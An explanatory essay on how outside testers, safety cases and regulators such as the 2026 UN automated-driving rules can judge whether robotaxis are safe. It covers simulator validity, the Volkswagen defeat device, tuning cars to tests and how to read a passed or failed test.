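Liu and colleagues also tested two real cars. One was a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires a human ready to intervene. They tried two situations from the competency test: a vehicle turning left across the car's path and a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. A dummy car and a dummy child rode on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over without damage. The testers added only a precise satellite positioning device to the Tesla, so that the platforms could start moving at the right moment.

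The Tesla passed all ten cases, five in each situation, at about 20 mph. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a car that crashed in a quarter of such cases would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. Autoware faced 132 simulated cases in the same two situations. The track test is better evidence about the method than about the car, because it shows that outsiders who can get a commercial car can test it without the manufacturer's help.

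The other car, a Lincoln fitted with Autoware, drove on an otherwise empty track while the testers fed simulated traffic into its software. In one run, a simulated vehicle ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. Testers can use this method to put a real car in dangerous traffic situations without endangering anybody. But they have to feed objects or altered camera images into the car's systems, so they need more access than they had to the Tesla. Testing the software in simulation also requires more access. An outsider could therefore run the competency test on a car bought from a dealer, but would normally need the developer's cooperation to estimate its crash rate.

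Most of the published results therefore concern one open-source system in a simulated copy of one site, in daylight and good weather, with its perception software switched off. The only traffic law tested was obeying traffic lights. The crash rate and the Tesla's software version are the same as in the May 2025 paper, so the results provide little evidence about current software. They provide none about Waymo or Apollo Go, and even good results might not carry over to public roads.

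Liu and his colleague Greg McGuire describe wider testing in *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver’s test*, published in The Hill. They say they have roughly 50 tests and have put a range of commercial systems through the licence test, finding several deficiencies that required software changes. They do not name the systems or describe the deficiencies, so readers cannot tell how serious the problems were.

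### Consumer ratings and China's standard

Consumer rating programmes, such as the US government's New Car Assessment Program and Euro NCAP, are a more familiar kind of outside test. They mainly measure how well a car protects people in a crash and whether particular features, such as automatic emergency braking, work in set situations. This is useful to know about a robotaxi too, since it may be in a crash that another driver causes. But a car with excellent airbags and emergency braking could still turn left at the wrong moment. The competency test covers more of the driving than these ratings, and the Driving Intelligence Test adds an estimated crash rate.

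China has instead set a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which takes effect in July 2027. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), manufacturers must run simulation, track and road tests while they develop and verify their systems. The standard also covers things the Michigan tests don't, including safety management throughout a product's life and, at Level 3, whether the car checks that its driver is ready to take over. However, tests that manufacturers run themselves are not external, even when the law requires them. The standard's value as independent assurance will depend on who else repeats those tests or checks the results.

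## What a passed test does and does not show

Imagine that a robotaxi has passed every case in an outside test, and a city official has to decide what that means for her streets. To get from "it passed" to "it is safe enough on the road", she has to accept five more claims:

- The scenarios cover the dangers that matter.
- Any simulator in the test behaves like the road.
- The fleet runs the software that passed.
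- The developer has not tuned the car to the test.
- A pass in one place holds in another.

If she is 90% sure of each of the five claims and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%. If one is false, the car may still be safe, but the pass is weaker evidence of that, or no evidence.

### Whether the scenarios cover the dangers

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compares existing test methods by their effectiveness and validity. An effective method finds defects quickly, cheaply and comprehensively. A valid method gives results that reflect how the car really drives, which means avoiding two kinds of error.

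A test can produce a false acceptance, where a car passes by luck. Suppose a car joins a main road at the same speed as a vehicle already on it, and they collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same moment. If one starts more than 10 metres further from that point than the other, they will miss each other even if the car ignores the other vehicle. Li and colleagues therefore count a case as relevant only if the car has to change its speed to pass the test. They make a similar criticism of published crash rates per mile, which is fair for miles on easy roads but weaker for a fleet on its normal routes, where the easy miles are part of the service.

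The other error is false rejection, where the tester blames the car for a crash it could not have avoided. Many automated tools look for crashes by steering other vehicles into the car's path. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 crashes produced by one such tool, which found that the other vehicles were to blame for 151 of them.

Their own method uses only situations where the tested car must give way and everyone else obeys the rules. They then calculate the hardest case the car could still pass. If the car needs four seconds to reach the crossing point and the speed limit on the main road is 14 metres per second, the hardest case has a vehicle approaching from 56 metres away. If the vehicle is any closer, the car should wait.

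A car that passes the hardest case may still fail an easier one. Li and colleagues tested eight open driving systems, four modular and four end-to-end. Five of them, including all four end-to-end systems, sometimes failed an easier case after passing a harder one. Where this happened, it affected between 1.7% and 7.3% of cases.

Testers also tend to assume that if a car completes a manoeuvre safely, it would be safe starting from any point along the way. This assumption held for none of the eight systems when accelerating and for only one when braking. Autoware, for example, needed 22 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second than from the same speed when it was already slowing down from 30. A braking test from 30 therefore could not replace one from 27.5. Li and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot support strong guarantees unless developers design their software to be consistent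 in these ways.

An outsider can't assume that a company running thousands of robotaxis has removed the inconsistencies seen in these research systems, although it may have had more reason and more opportunity to do so. She can avoid relying on consistency by drawing test cases at random, in proportion to how often they occur on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose measuring the probability of failure in a scenario chosen this way.

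A tester can also include more hard cases and weight the results by how often each type occurs on the road, as in importance sampling. If easy, medium and hard cut-ins make up 90%, 9% and 1% of those on the road, and the car fails 0%, 1% and 10% of them, its overall failure rate is 0.19%. An unweighted test with equal numbers of each would give 3.7%. The weighting requires good data on how often each type occurs, and it leaves out any danger that nobody has listed.

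Without such data, a tester can run every scenario on her list and still not know how much risk remains. She can't determine it from the number of faults she finds, either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of those could improve safety less than fixing one fault that appears every week.

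### Whether the simulator behaves like the road

To validate a simulator, researchers run the same test in simulation and in reality and compare the results, as UN guidelines recommend. They can compare the sensor data, the vehicle's response to its controls, the path it takes, or whether it passes. Comparing whether it passes is the most direct check for a safety claim, but it is rare. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 included sensor or perception measures, 34 included safety outcomes such as collision rates, and only eight gave a rate of passes, failures or disengagements. More realistic images may not change how the car drives, but a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car only just stops in time.

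The Michigan traffic simulator matched human crash statistics, but Liu and colleagues had no real data for checking its traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), which is mainly about simulated rain, describes a fuller standard for simulated traffic that also includes crash severity, near misses, following distances and yielding.

Simulated drivers can crash as often as real ones but for different reasons, which matters because an automated car may not drive like the people around it. For example, simulated drivers might follow closely but always react at once, while real drivers leave more room but occasionally look away. Both groups might have three crashes per million miles. But a robotaxi that often brakes for no reason would rarely be hit from behind in the simulator, and would be hit more often on the road, where some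 of the drivers behind it would be looking at their phones.

Two recent experiments directly compared real and simulated driving tests. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around obstacles on an indoor track and repeated the tests in a digital copy of the track. They also tested mixed reality, in which a computer inserts virtual objects into the real car's sensor data as it drives. Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, used a full-size car on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. The software controlled only the steering, and the speed was fixed at 20 kilometres per hour. They compared an ordinary simulation with one that used images reconstructed from recordings of the street.

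| Test | Failures in reality | In ordinary simulation | With more realistic sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model car, end-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Model car, modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Model car, end-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Full-size car, end-to-end, Munich street | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The ordinary simulation was too harsh in two of these tests and too lenient in the other two, so a tester could not correct the error by adding a safety margin. On the model car's easier course, both systems passed every run in reality and in simulation, so a tester who validated the simulator only on that course would have found no error.

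There were few runs, but the researchers also found why the modular system failed. When they gave it the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car passed all eight runs. The fault was in its perception, and it hadn't shown up in simulation because the simulated sensor data was too clean.

Two tests can give the same result even when the car drives differently in each. In the more realistic Munich simulation, the car was outside the researchers' comparison corridor 67% of the time, by about half a metre on average. It still passed, but the only other vehicles in the simulation were parked, and a deviation of that size would matter more beside a cyclist.

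Simulators also give conflicting results mainly in dangerous situations. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a simple simulator with a more detailed one and found that most of their matching results were passes. Both showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. Of the scenarios that Autoware passed in the simple simulator, it failed about 18% in the detailed one.

Simulation can be useful without being accurate, provided that the tester knows how it errs. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes a method in which researchers replay events from real drives, such as junctions and stops, in a simulator and measure how closely the two sets of results correlate. They then run many more events in simulation alone and use them to make the estimate from the road more precise. If the simulated results account for half of the variation in the real ones, enough simulated events can make the estimate about as precise as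 one based on twice as much road data. The estimate still depends on the real drives, and a simulator whose results bear no relation to them adds nothing.

Pairing real drives with simulated ones works well for quantities that every drive produces, such as how well the car keeps to the centre of its lane, which the road tests in *Sim2Val* measured. It helps much less with crashes, because a safe fleet has very few real crashes to pair with simulated ones, and a simulator that predicts lane-keeping well might still predict crashes badly.

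### Whether the fleet runs the software that passed

A test result applies only to the release and configuration tested, and that configuration may be unusual. The Michigan simulation tests ran Autoware without its perception software. Physical tests can change the vehicle too. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. One, who worked for a testing company, said they had to fit cars with extra cameras, positioning units, communication equipment and devices that read the car's internal signals before a test could start. Another pointed out that simulating the software alone cannot expose hardware failures or delays.

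An inspector can check fairly easily whether cars in the fleet run the same software that was tested. The tester can compute a cryptographic hash of the tested software, a short code that changes if even one character of the software changes, and the inspector can compare it with the hashes from cars picked at random. The inspector would also have to check the maps and settings, which can change how the same software drives.

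Developers might reply that they update their software too often for any certificate to last. This is a problem for track tests, but less so for simulation, because a computer can repeat all 2,349 runs of the Michigan competency test for every release. Lambertenghi and Weissl's review calls for methods that identify which earlier results a change affects, so that testers need not repeat every test or assume that every result still holds. Even the developer can't list how a retrained neural network's behaviour has changed, so repeating the whole simulated test is safer in that case.

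### Whether the developer tuned the car to the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car follows a set pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. The software used readings such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these readings matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

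Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly on the rollers in laboratory emissions tests but not on the road. This is the hardest case for any outside test, because the laboratory measurements were correct and repeating the test a thousand times would have given the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

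Driving software could detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would on the road. It could recognise a test track from its position data, and it could learn to tell a foam dummy from a child in its camera images. A developer who trained a network on many hours of track driving might produce this difference in behaviour by accident.

Ordinary optimisation is more common and harder to condemn. A developer who learns that the test includes pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk will work on that, and the car will get better at it on real roads too. But it may improve much more in the tested cases than elsewhere. This happened with a crash test that the IIHS introduced in 2012, in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with good ratings in that test and ran it on the passenger's side. The protection for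 drivers was real, but only one of the seven protected passengers well enough for a good rating.

A passed retest can overstate how well a car will handle new situations. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that after a failed certification test, developers need to diagnose and correct the problem quickly before the next attempt. If a car fails 10 of 100 test cases and the developer fixes only those 10, it will pass all 100 on the retest. But if the repairs don't carry over to other situations, the car will still fail about 10% of new cases.

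To guard against narrow repairs that fix only the cases a car has already failed, the tester can use new cases, either drawn at random or kept secret. Random cases work well for this. A developer can prepare for random cut-ins by building a car that handles every possible one, which is what the tester wants. Mcity proposes giving every company the same number of cases at each difficulty level, which would keep a random test fair. A secret case is fully secret only the first time each company faces it, because the car's sensors record it and the developer can study the recording afterwards.

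Neither remedy would have caught Volkswagen. Even with a random pattern of speeds on the rollers, the software could still have recognised the test because the steering wheel stayed straight. To catch software that recognises a test, investigators have to compare the car's behaviour in the test with its behaviour elsewhere. They can't stage dangerous crossings on a public street, but mild ones happen there every day. If a car starts braking one second after a pedestrian steps out on the track but two seconds after in similar encounters in the city, investigators should find out why. To make this comparison, they would need the fleet's recordings or their own cameras at a few junctions.

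### Whether a pass carries over to another place

The end-to-end system in the model-car experiment learned from 50 laps in one room, where it passed all its real tests. In a second room, with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a busier background, it left the track in all three runs. The modular system, which detected obstacles with lidar instead of a camera, completed all three. Much smaller changes can also matter. Li and colleagues refer to earlier tests in which rotating a traffic situation on the map, with every distance and speed unchanged, turned a pass into a failure.

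The modular system's results give some support to a single national test, since they show that good performance can carry over to a new place. Defenders of such a test can also point out that a driving licence is valid in cities its holder has never seen, and that roads within a country follow common standards. But whether performance carries over depends on the sensors and the training, which an outsider usually can't inspect, so the best response is to run a short local test. If a car passes all 60 of 60 random cases in the new city, its failure rate in such cases is probably below 5%. This test would quickly reveal a problem like the one in the second room, but not a rare local hazard such as a tram line that the cars cross once a month.

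### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

A single collision disproves the claim that a car always stops for pedestrians at a given distance, but no number of passes can prove it. A failure is also stronger evidence than a pass when the claim is about probability. If a good car fails one case in 1,000 and a bad one fails one in ten, a pass is only 1.11 times as likely with the good car, but a failure is 100 times as likely with the bad one. A tester who doesn't know which car she has would need about 44 passes in a row to offset the evidence from one failure.

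Drawing a conclusion from a failure also requires fewer of the five premises. A failure matters even if the test omitted other dangers, and it is more worrying if the developer had tuned the car to the test. The tester must still show that the case was fair and the result was real. Some of the 192 crashes were not the car's fault and should not count as failures, and the Munich car failed every run in an ordinary simulation of a street it could drive without trouble. A simulated failure is therefore a strong reason to repeat the case on a track, but it doesn't always show that the real car would fail.

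A real failure in a test also does not show how often the problem occurs in traffic. A car that hits a dummy in one staged case may encounter that situation daily or once in 5,000 years. The failure justifies an investigation and a repair, but deciding whether to stop the whole fleet requires estimating how often the situation arises and how badly people would be hurt.

### What a pass supports

A pass can rule out gross incompetence, because a car that fails one case in ten has about a 0.5% chance of passing all 50 cases in a new random sample. Running the old and new releases through the same cases can also show whether an update has made the car worse. This works even in an imperfect simulator, because many of its errors will affect both releases equally, but passing in such a simulator is weak evidence that either release will drive well on the road.

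If the test cases are chosen at random, a pass also supports a numerical claim about the range they came from. Suppose a car avoids a collision in all 300 daylight crossings drawn at random from a stated range of speeds and distances. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that this release hits pedestrians in fewer than 1% of such crossings on that track. That result is useful, but a rate just under 1% would be a poor record in a city, because a fleet that met 1,000 such crossings a day would hit almost ten people daily. The official should therefore ask for the range of cases and the number of runs as well as the result.

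## Safety cases and what regulators accept as assurance

The city official could also ask the company to explain how its test results and everything else it knows about the car show that the car is safe enough for her streets. A structured explanation of this kind is called a safety case. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The UN rules for automated driving, which governments adopted in June 2026, also rely heavily on them.

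A safety case differs from a folder of test reports because it includes an argument. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed that a safety case for a low-speed automated vehicle should cover the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the testing and the company's safety management, and should include an argument that all this is complete enough to support the safety claim. It also proposed separate cases for the manufacturer and the operator. This makes sense for robotaxis, because a well-designed car can still be dangerous if the operator leaves its sensors dirty or sends it into streets it was not built for. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) finds that developers can no longer make their case just by collecting the documents that engineering standards require, and recommends building the argument while designing the car.

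### A safety case for a left turn

Suppose a robotaxi works on city streets with a 30 mph limit (the numbers here are invented), and its developer claims that the current release turns left across oncoming traffic without unreasonable risk of colliding with an oncoming vehicle. The car needs at most five seconds to clear the oncoming lane, and the developer adds a one-second margin. A vehicle travelling at the limit covers about 80 metres in those six seconds. The developer divides its claim into four smaller ones.

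| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects oncoming vehicles up to 100 metres away | It detected 9,990 of 10,000 vehicles in recordings from the city |
| It turns only if no detected vehicle will arrive within six seconds | 3,000 random simulated turns without a collision |
| It clears the oncoming lane within five seconds | 200 timed turns on a test track, the slowest taking 4.6 seconds |
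| Nothing important is missing from the first three claims | 400,000 turns in service without a collision |

The argument is that a car will not be hit if it sees every vehicle close enough to matter, waits for a gap and gets out of the way in time. The service record is a check on this reasoning. By the bound for a clean record, the collision rate is below one in 133,000 turns with 95% confidence.

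An assessor could start with the 100-metre range, which gives six seconds' warning only of vehicles travelling at 37 mph or less. At 45 mph, a driver who is just out of range when the turn begins will arrive after five seconds, as the robotaxi is leaving the lane. The developer has assumed that oncoming drivers roughly obey the speed limit, but has not listed this as a claim or supplied evidence for it.

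The detection figure could be too high if engineers used the car's own software to find the 10,000 vehicles in the recordings, because any vehicle the software missed would be left out of the total. The assessor should ask for a sample labelled by hand, including junctions where a lorry waiting to turn the other way hides the oncoming lane.

The track times are accurate, but they were measured without pedestrians. In the city, a pedestrian may be crossing the side street that the robotaxi is turning into. If the car stops for her, its rear end stays in the oncoming lane until she has crossed. The car may handle pedestrians and gaps in traffic well separately and still be dangerous when it has to handle both at once.

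The assessor should also ask which releases drove the 400,000 turns. If the current release drove only 40,000 of them, its own record shows only that the collision rate is below one in 13,000 turns. A fleet that makes 5,000 such turns a day could stay within that limit and still have a collision about every three days.

Engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim. The developer can respond to a defeater by adding evidence, narrowing the claim or improving the car. In this example, it could measure traffic speed at each junction and exclude the junctions with fast traffic, and it could program the car to wait until the crosswalk is clear before turning. The assessor found all four problems without understanding the neural network, but she needed the recordings, the test conditions and the release history, which outsiders rarely get.

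### UL 4600 and Waymo's criteria

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, is a guide to writing and checking safety cases. Philip Koopman led its development. It lists the subjects that a safety case must address and gives many examples of hazards and common mistakes, so developers are more likely to notice a hazard they hadn't considered, such as a pedestrian in a side street. It sets no pass mark for safety and prescribes no particular test.

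The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the case is no longer true. For the left turn, a useful indicator would be how often an oncoming driver has to brake hard. If the safety case implies that this happens once in 10,000 turns and the fleet records it once in 1,000, something in the case is wrong, and the developer can find out before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, but the assessor can work for the developer if she is sufficiently independent of the people who built the system.

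Waymo has published much of its method. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), all of Waymo, treats the decision to approve a new deployment as an assessment of the remaining risk and proposes criteria for the review. The company's approach covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the daily running of the service. Other developers, regulators and critics can check the published criteria for omissions. But the criteria only describe what the company checks, so an outsider cannot tell from them how close a particular release came to failing, or whether she would have approved it on the same evidence.

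### The developer as author

The main objection to safety cases is that the developer writes the argument, selects the evidence and may pay the assessor. Someone who sets out to show that a car is safe tends to find reasons why it is. Selective evidence can mislead even when every result is genuine. If a mediocre car has a 5% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one, and the developer could include only the passes in the safety case.

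In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway, so they treated the work largely as paperwork.

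Defenders reply that the developer has to write the case because nobody else knows the system well enough. A written argument also states assumptions that critics can challenge, which a bare declaration that the car is safe does not. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but have organisations write shorter ones in-house and call them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of reassurance.

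The reply is convincing about who should write the case, but it does not justify letting the same company control the checking. A regulator could choose the assessor and pay her from a levy on the industry. It could also require developers to register their tests in advance and report every result, so that they couldn't run 20 tests and submit only one. These measures cost money and slow approval. They also require assessors who understand driving software, and many of those people work for the developers or want to work for them. Even an independent assessor can miss a hazard, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case suggests, so assessors also need access to raw data and enough time to examine it.

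### What the UN rules require

On June 24, 2026, governments at a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the official reports of the negotiations. In March, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

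From development until after the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning documented processes for finding, judging and controlling risks. According to the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this includes periodic independent audits, both internal and external. These audits examine the company more than the car. They can show that engineers have a way to report faults and that somebody has the authority to stop a release.

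How much an audit establishes depends on whether the auditor checks that a process works or only that it exists. GlobalAutoRegs lists proposed edits to the guidance that will accompany the rules. One would drop the word "effective" from a reference to "effective communication channels". Another would replace the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training with a check that they have and maintain training plans. The proposers wanted to streamline the text, and shorter guidance is easier to apply. But an auditor can confirm from a few documents that a channel and a plan exist. To learn whether they work, she would have to ask, for example, what happened the last time an engineer tried to delay a release.

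The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, an approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, while under the Global Technical Regulation the reviewer may be a designated assessor, depending on the country. Regulators also audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers what is reasonably foreseeable. In the left-turn example, a regulator should use this audit to ask about speeding drivers and pedestrians in the side street.

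Testing combines simulation, tracks and public roads. Because a simulator can make a system look safer or less safe than it is, the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible and explain their limits. The authority judges whether the test environments are suitable and can demand demonstrations or more tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers these confirmatory tests and the rest of the assessment.

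A small number of confirmatory tests can reveal a lot about a large body of evidence. Suppose the authority picks 20 of the developer's 3,000 simulated left turns at random and repeats them on a track. If the simulator gave the wrong result in 10% of the 3,000 turns, the authority has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If it was wrong in 1%, the chance is only 18%. Confirmatory tests are therefore likely to expose a simulator that is often wrong, but much less likely to catch one that is wrong only in rare, dangerous cases.

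After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and update its hazard analysis. Each car must record safety-related data, protect it from tampering and make it available in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret it. The officials investigating Cruise depended on what company staff showed them and pointed out. A standard recorder would reduce that dependence if it captures the relevant events and officials retrieve the data.

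The rules for driving behaviour are mostly general. Sidley quotes the draft as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that, when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the first requirement depends on who causes a crash. The draft's wording does not settle who caused the crash if the robotaxi turns left in front of a driver doing 45 mph in a 30 mph zone. The manufacturer can argue that the speeding driver caused it, and a regulator could reply that people speed there every day and the software should expect it.

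### Why the rules rely less on pass/fail tests

One reason is that UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, and a left-turn test for a robotaxi would reveal little about a lorry that stays on motorways. Fixed tests also encourage developers to tune their software to pass them, and a result applies only to the release tested. A safety management system is supposed to govern every later release too. The negotiators also had to write rules both for countries that approve vehicles before sale and for countries that let manufacturers certify their own. The international carmakers' association praised the drafts for accommodating both approaches.

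This approach makes developers consider dangers specific to their own cars and keeps their duties in force after approval. Its main drawback is the lack of a common measure of safety. If two companies each submit a persuasive 1,000-page safety case, the public cannot tell which car is safer, and two authorities could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence. Regulators can also explain a failed test more easily than an expert's view that an argument is unconvincing, whether to a court or to a minister under pressure to approve a national carmaker.

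EU rules on automated valet parking show that regulators can write specific tests when the task is narrow enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits cars using these systems to 30 kilometres per hour and requires them to avoid hitting anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in the path ahead. Testers place an object in set positions, including behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps and in the middle of a parking space. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand more scenarios.

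The manufacturer still specifies the size of the object used in these tests, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect. If it specifies a standing toddler, the standard test will not show whether the car stops for a crawling baby. The authority can ask for that case, but only if someone there thinks of it. Pass/fail tests and expert judgement therefore complement each other, and the UN rules would give outsiders more to rely on if they added a small set of compulsory tests with published results. That may still happen, because GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments.

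### Unreasonable risk and the careful driver

"Unreasonable risk" is an old term in vehicle law. The American statute on motor vehicle safety defines safety as protection from unreasonable risk of crashes, injury and death. The international standard for automotive electronics defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. Neither definition sets a numerical limit, and neither do the UN rules. Some flexibility is sensible, since people accept more risk from an ambulance on an emergency call than from a taxi. But without a limit, a developer who has shown how large a risk is must still persuade someone that it is reasonable.

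The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, goes further and gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. At 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the American human rate in the RAND study. To demonstrate this rate from its driving record alone, a fleet would need to drive about 900 million miles without a death, which would take 1,500 cars more than two years of driving day and night. The figure is therefore more useful as a target in a safety case, where other evidence can count, than as something a new fleet could demonstrate on the road.

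The UN rules also require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers cover 80% of all miles but have only 50% of the crashes. Their crash rate is then 62.5% of the average. If the average is 3.0 crashes per million miles, careful drivers have about 1.9, so a robotaxi with 2.5 crashes less often than the average driver but considerably more often than careful drivers.

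The law commissions of Scotland and of England and Wales had considered this standard alongside two others in a joint review for the British government. The Scottish Law Commission lists the other two as "safer than the average human driver" and "as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident". The second of these is the most demanding of the three, since even careful drivers sometimes make mistakes. Some of the people consulted thought all three were too low. The review also considered whether a standard can be measured and who bears the risk. A fleet could cut deaths among car occupants from ten to four while raising deaths among pedestrians from three to five. It would save four lives overall, but pedestrians would have good reason to object.

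Regulators still have to turn the standard into something they can check. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the draft guidance says that manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the standard, taking national differences into account. They may combine several approaches, and none is presumed better than the others. A British proposal, summarised in the same document, distinguishes approaches based on a reference driver from those based on behaviour.

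A reference driver is a model of how a good human would respond, which the developer compares with its software in the same situation. The result depends heavily on how quickly the model is assumed to react and how hard it brakes. An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, describes a driver who starts braking 0.75 seconds after perceiving a danger and can then slow by about 7.6 metres per second every second. At 12 metres per second (27 mph), that driver stops within 18.5 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds and slows by 6 metres per second every second needs 30 metres, though many people would call that driver competent too. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead and the robotaxi hits her, the first driver would have stopped in time, but the second would also have hit her.

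A behaviour-based alternative is to check whether the car does what careful drivers do, such as slowing down near parked vans before anyone steps out. This can capture good habits that an emergency-braking model leaves out. But somebody has to list the behaviours, and a car can show all of them and still crash because it failed to detect a cyclist.

The guidance reasonably allows different approaches, since nobody has shown that one is best and a bad compulsory model could make cars worse. The danger is that each manufacturer will choose the approach that suits its car. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, argued that comparison with a human driver is not enough without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' lobby, also had concerns about the wording and asked for terms that can be verified. The two groups would probably disagree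 about where to set the limits, but both have reason to want limits they can check. Regulators could ask every manufacturer to report its results against one shared reference driver, in addition to using its preferred approach.

### When the rules take effect

News reports gave conflicting dates for when the framework would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said in June that it would do so in roughly one month. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) quoted an official of the responsible UN working party, who expected January 2027. The official's date was right for UN Regulation No. 185. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, around January 30, 2027, unless more than a fifth of the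 parties to the 1958 agreement on vehicle rules object.

As of early December 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 is still legally a draft. At least 13 of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement would have to object to stop the regulation, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. Individual countries can opt out even if it takes effect.

The Global Technical Regulation falls under a different agreement, from 1998, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. The vote in June established the regulation, but it doesn't bind manufacturers in any country until that country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start that process, and to tell the UN forum why if it finds that it cannot adopt the regulation. The Geneva vote therefore commits the United States to consider the rules but sets no deadline for applying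 them.

### Who judges in each country

| Regime | Who decides | Main evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national approval authority | Manufacturer's documents, audits and tests | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards |
| United Kingdom, under the Automated Vehicles Act | The government | Evidence that the vehicle drives safely and legally by itself | Before use, with monitoring and investigations afterwards |
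| China, from July 2027 | The government | Simulation, track and road tests, and safety management | Before sale, with duties throughout the product's life |
| United States (federal) | The manufacturer, though the regulator can order a recall | Compliance with equipment standards, then crash reports and investigations | Mostly after deployment |
| California | Two state agencies | Permit applications, testing history and incident reports | Before driverless service, with power to suspend |

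In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval, which is a national authority's decision that a vehicle model meets the rules. The authority or a technical service working for it does the assessment. Since 2022, fully automated vehicles have been eligible for approval in specific uses, with a cap of 1,500 registrations per type per year. At that rate, a fleet the size of Waymo's would take almost three years to build. The cap limits the harm a faulty model can do. In March 2026, the European Commission made it possible to lift the cap for valet parking as a first step, and the EU will probably also adopt the new UN regulation.

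Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 185 will recognise one another's approvals, so a robotaxi that passes in one can be sold in the others without further checks. This avoids much duplicated work, but it makes every country dependent on the weakest authority that a manufacturer might choose. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also applied to authorities receiving an approval. The British representative answered that they applied only to the authority granting it. That is logical, because the granting authority does the assessment, but officials in the receiving country may be unable to tell whether it did the job well.

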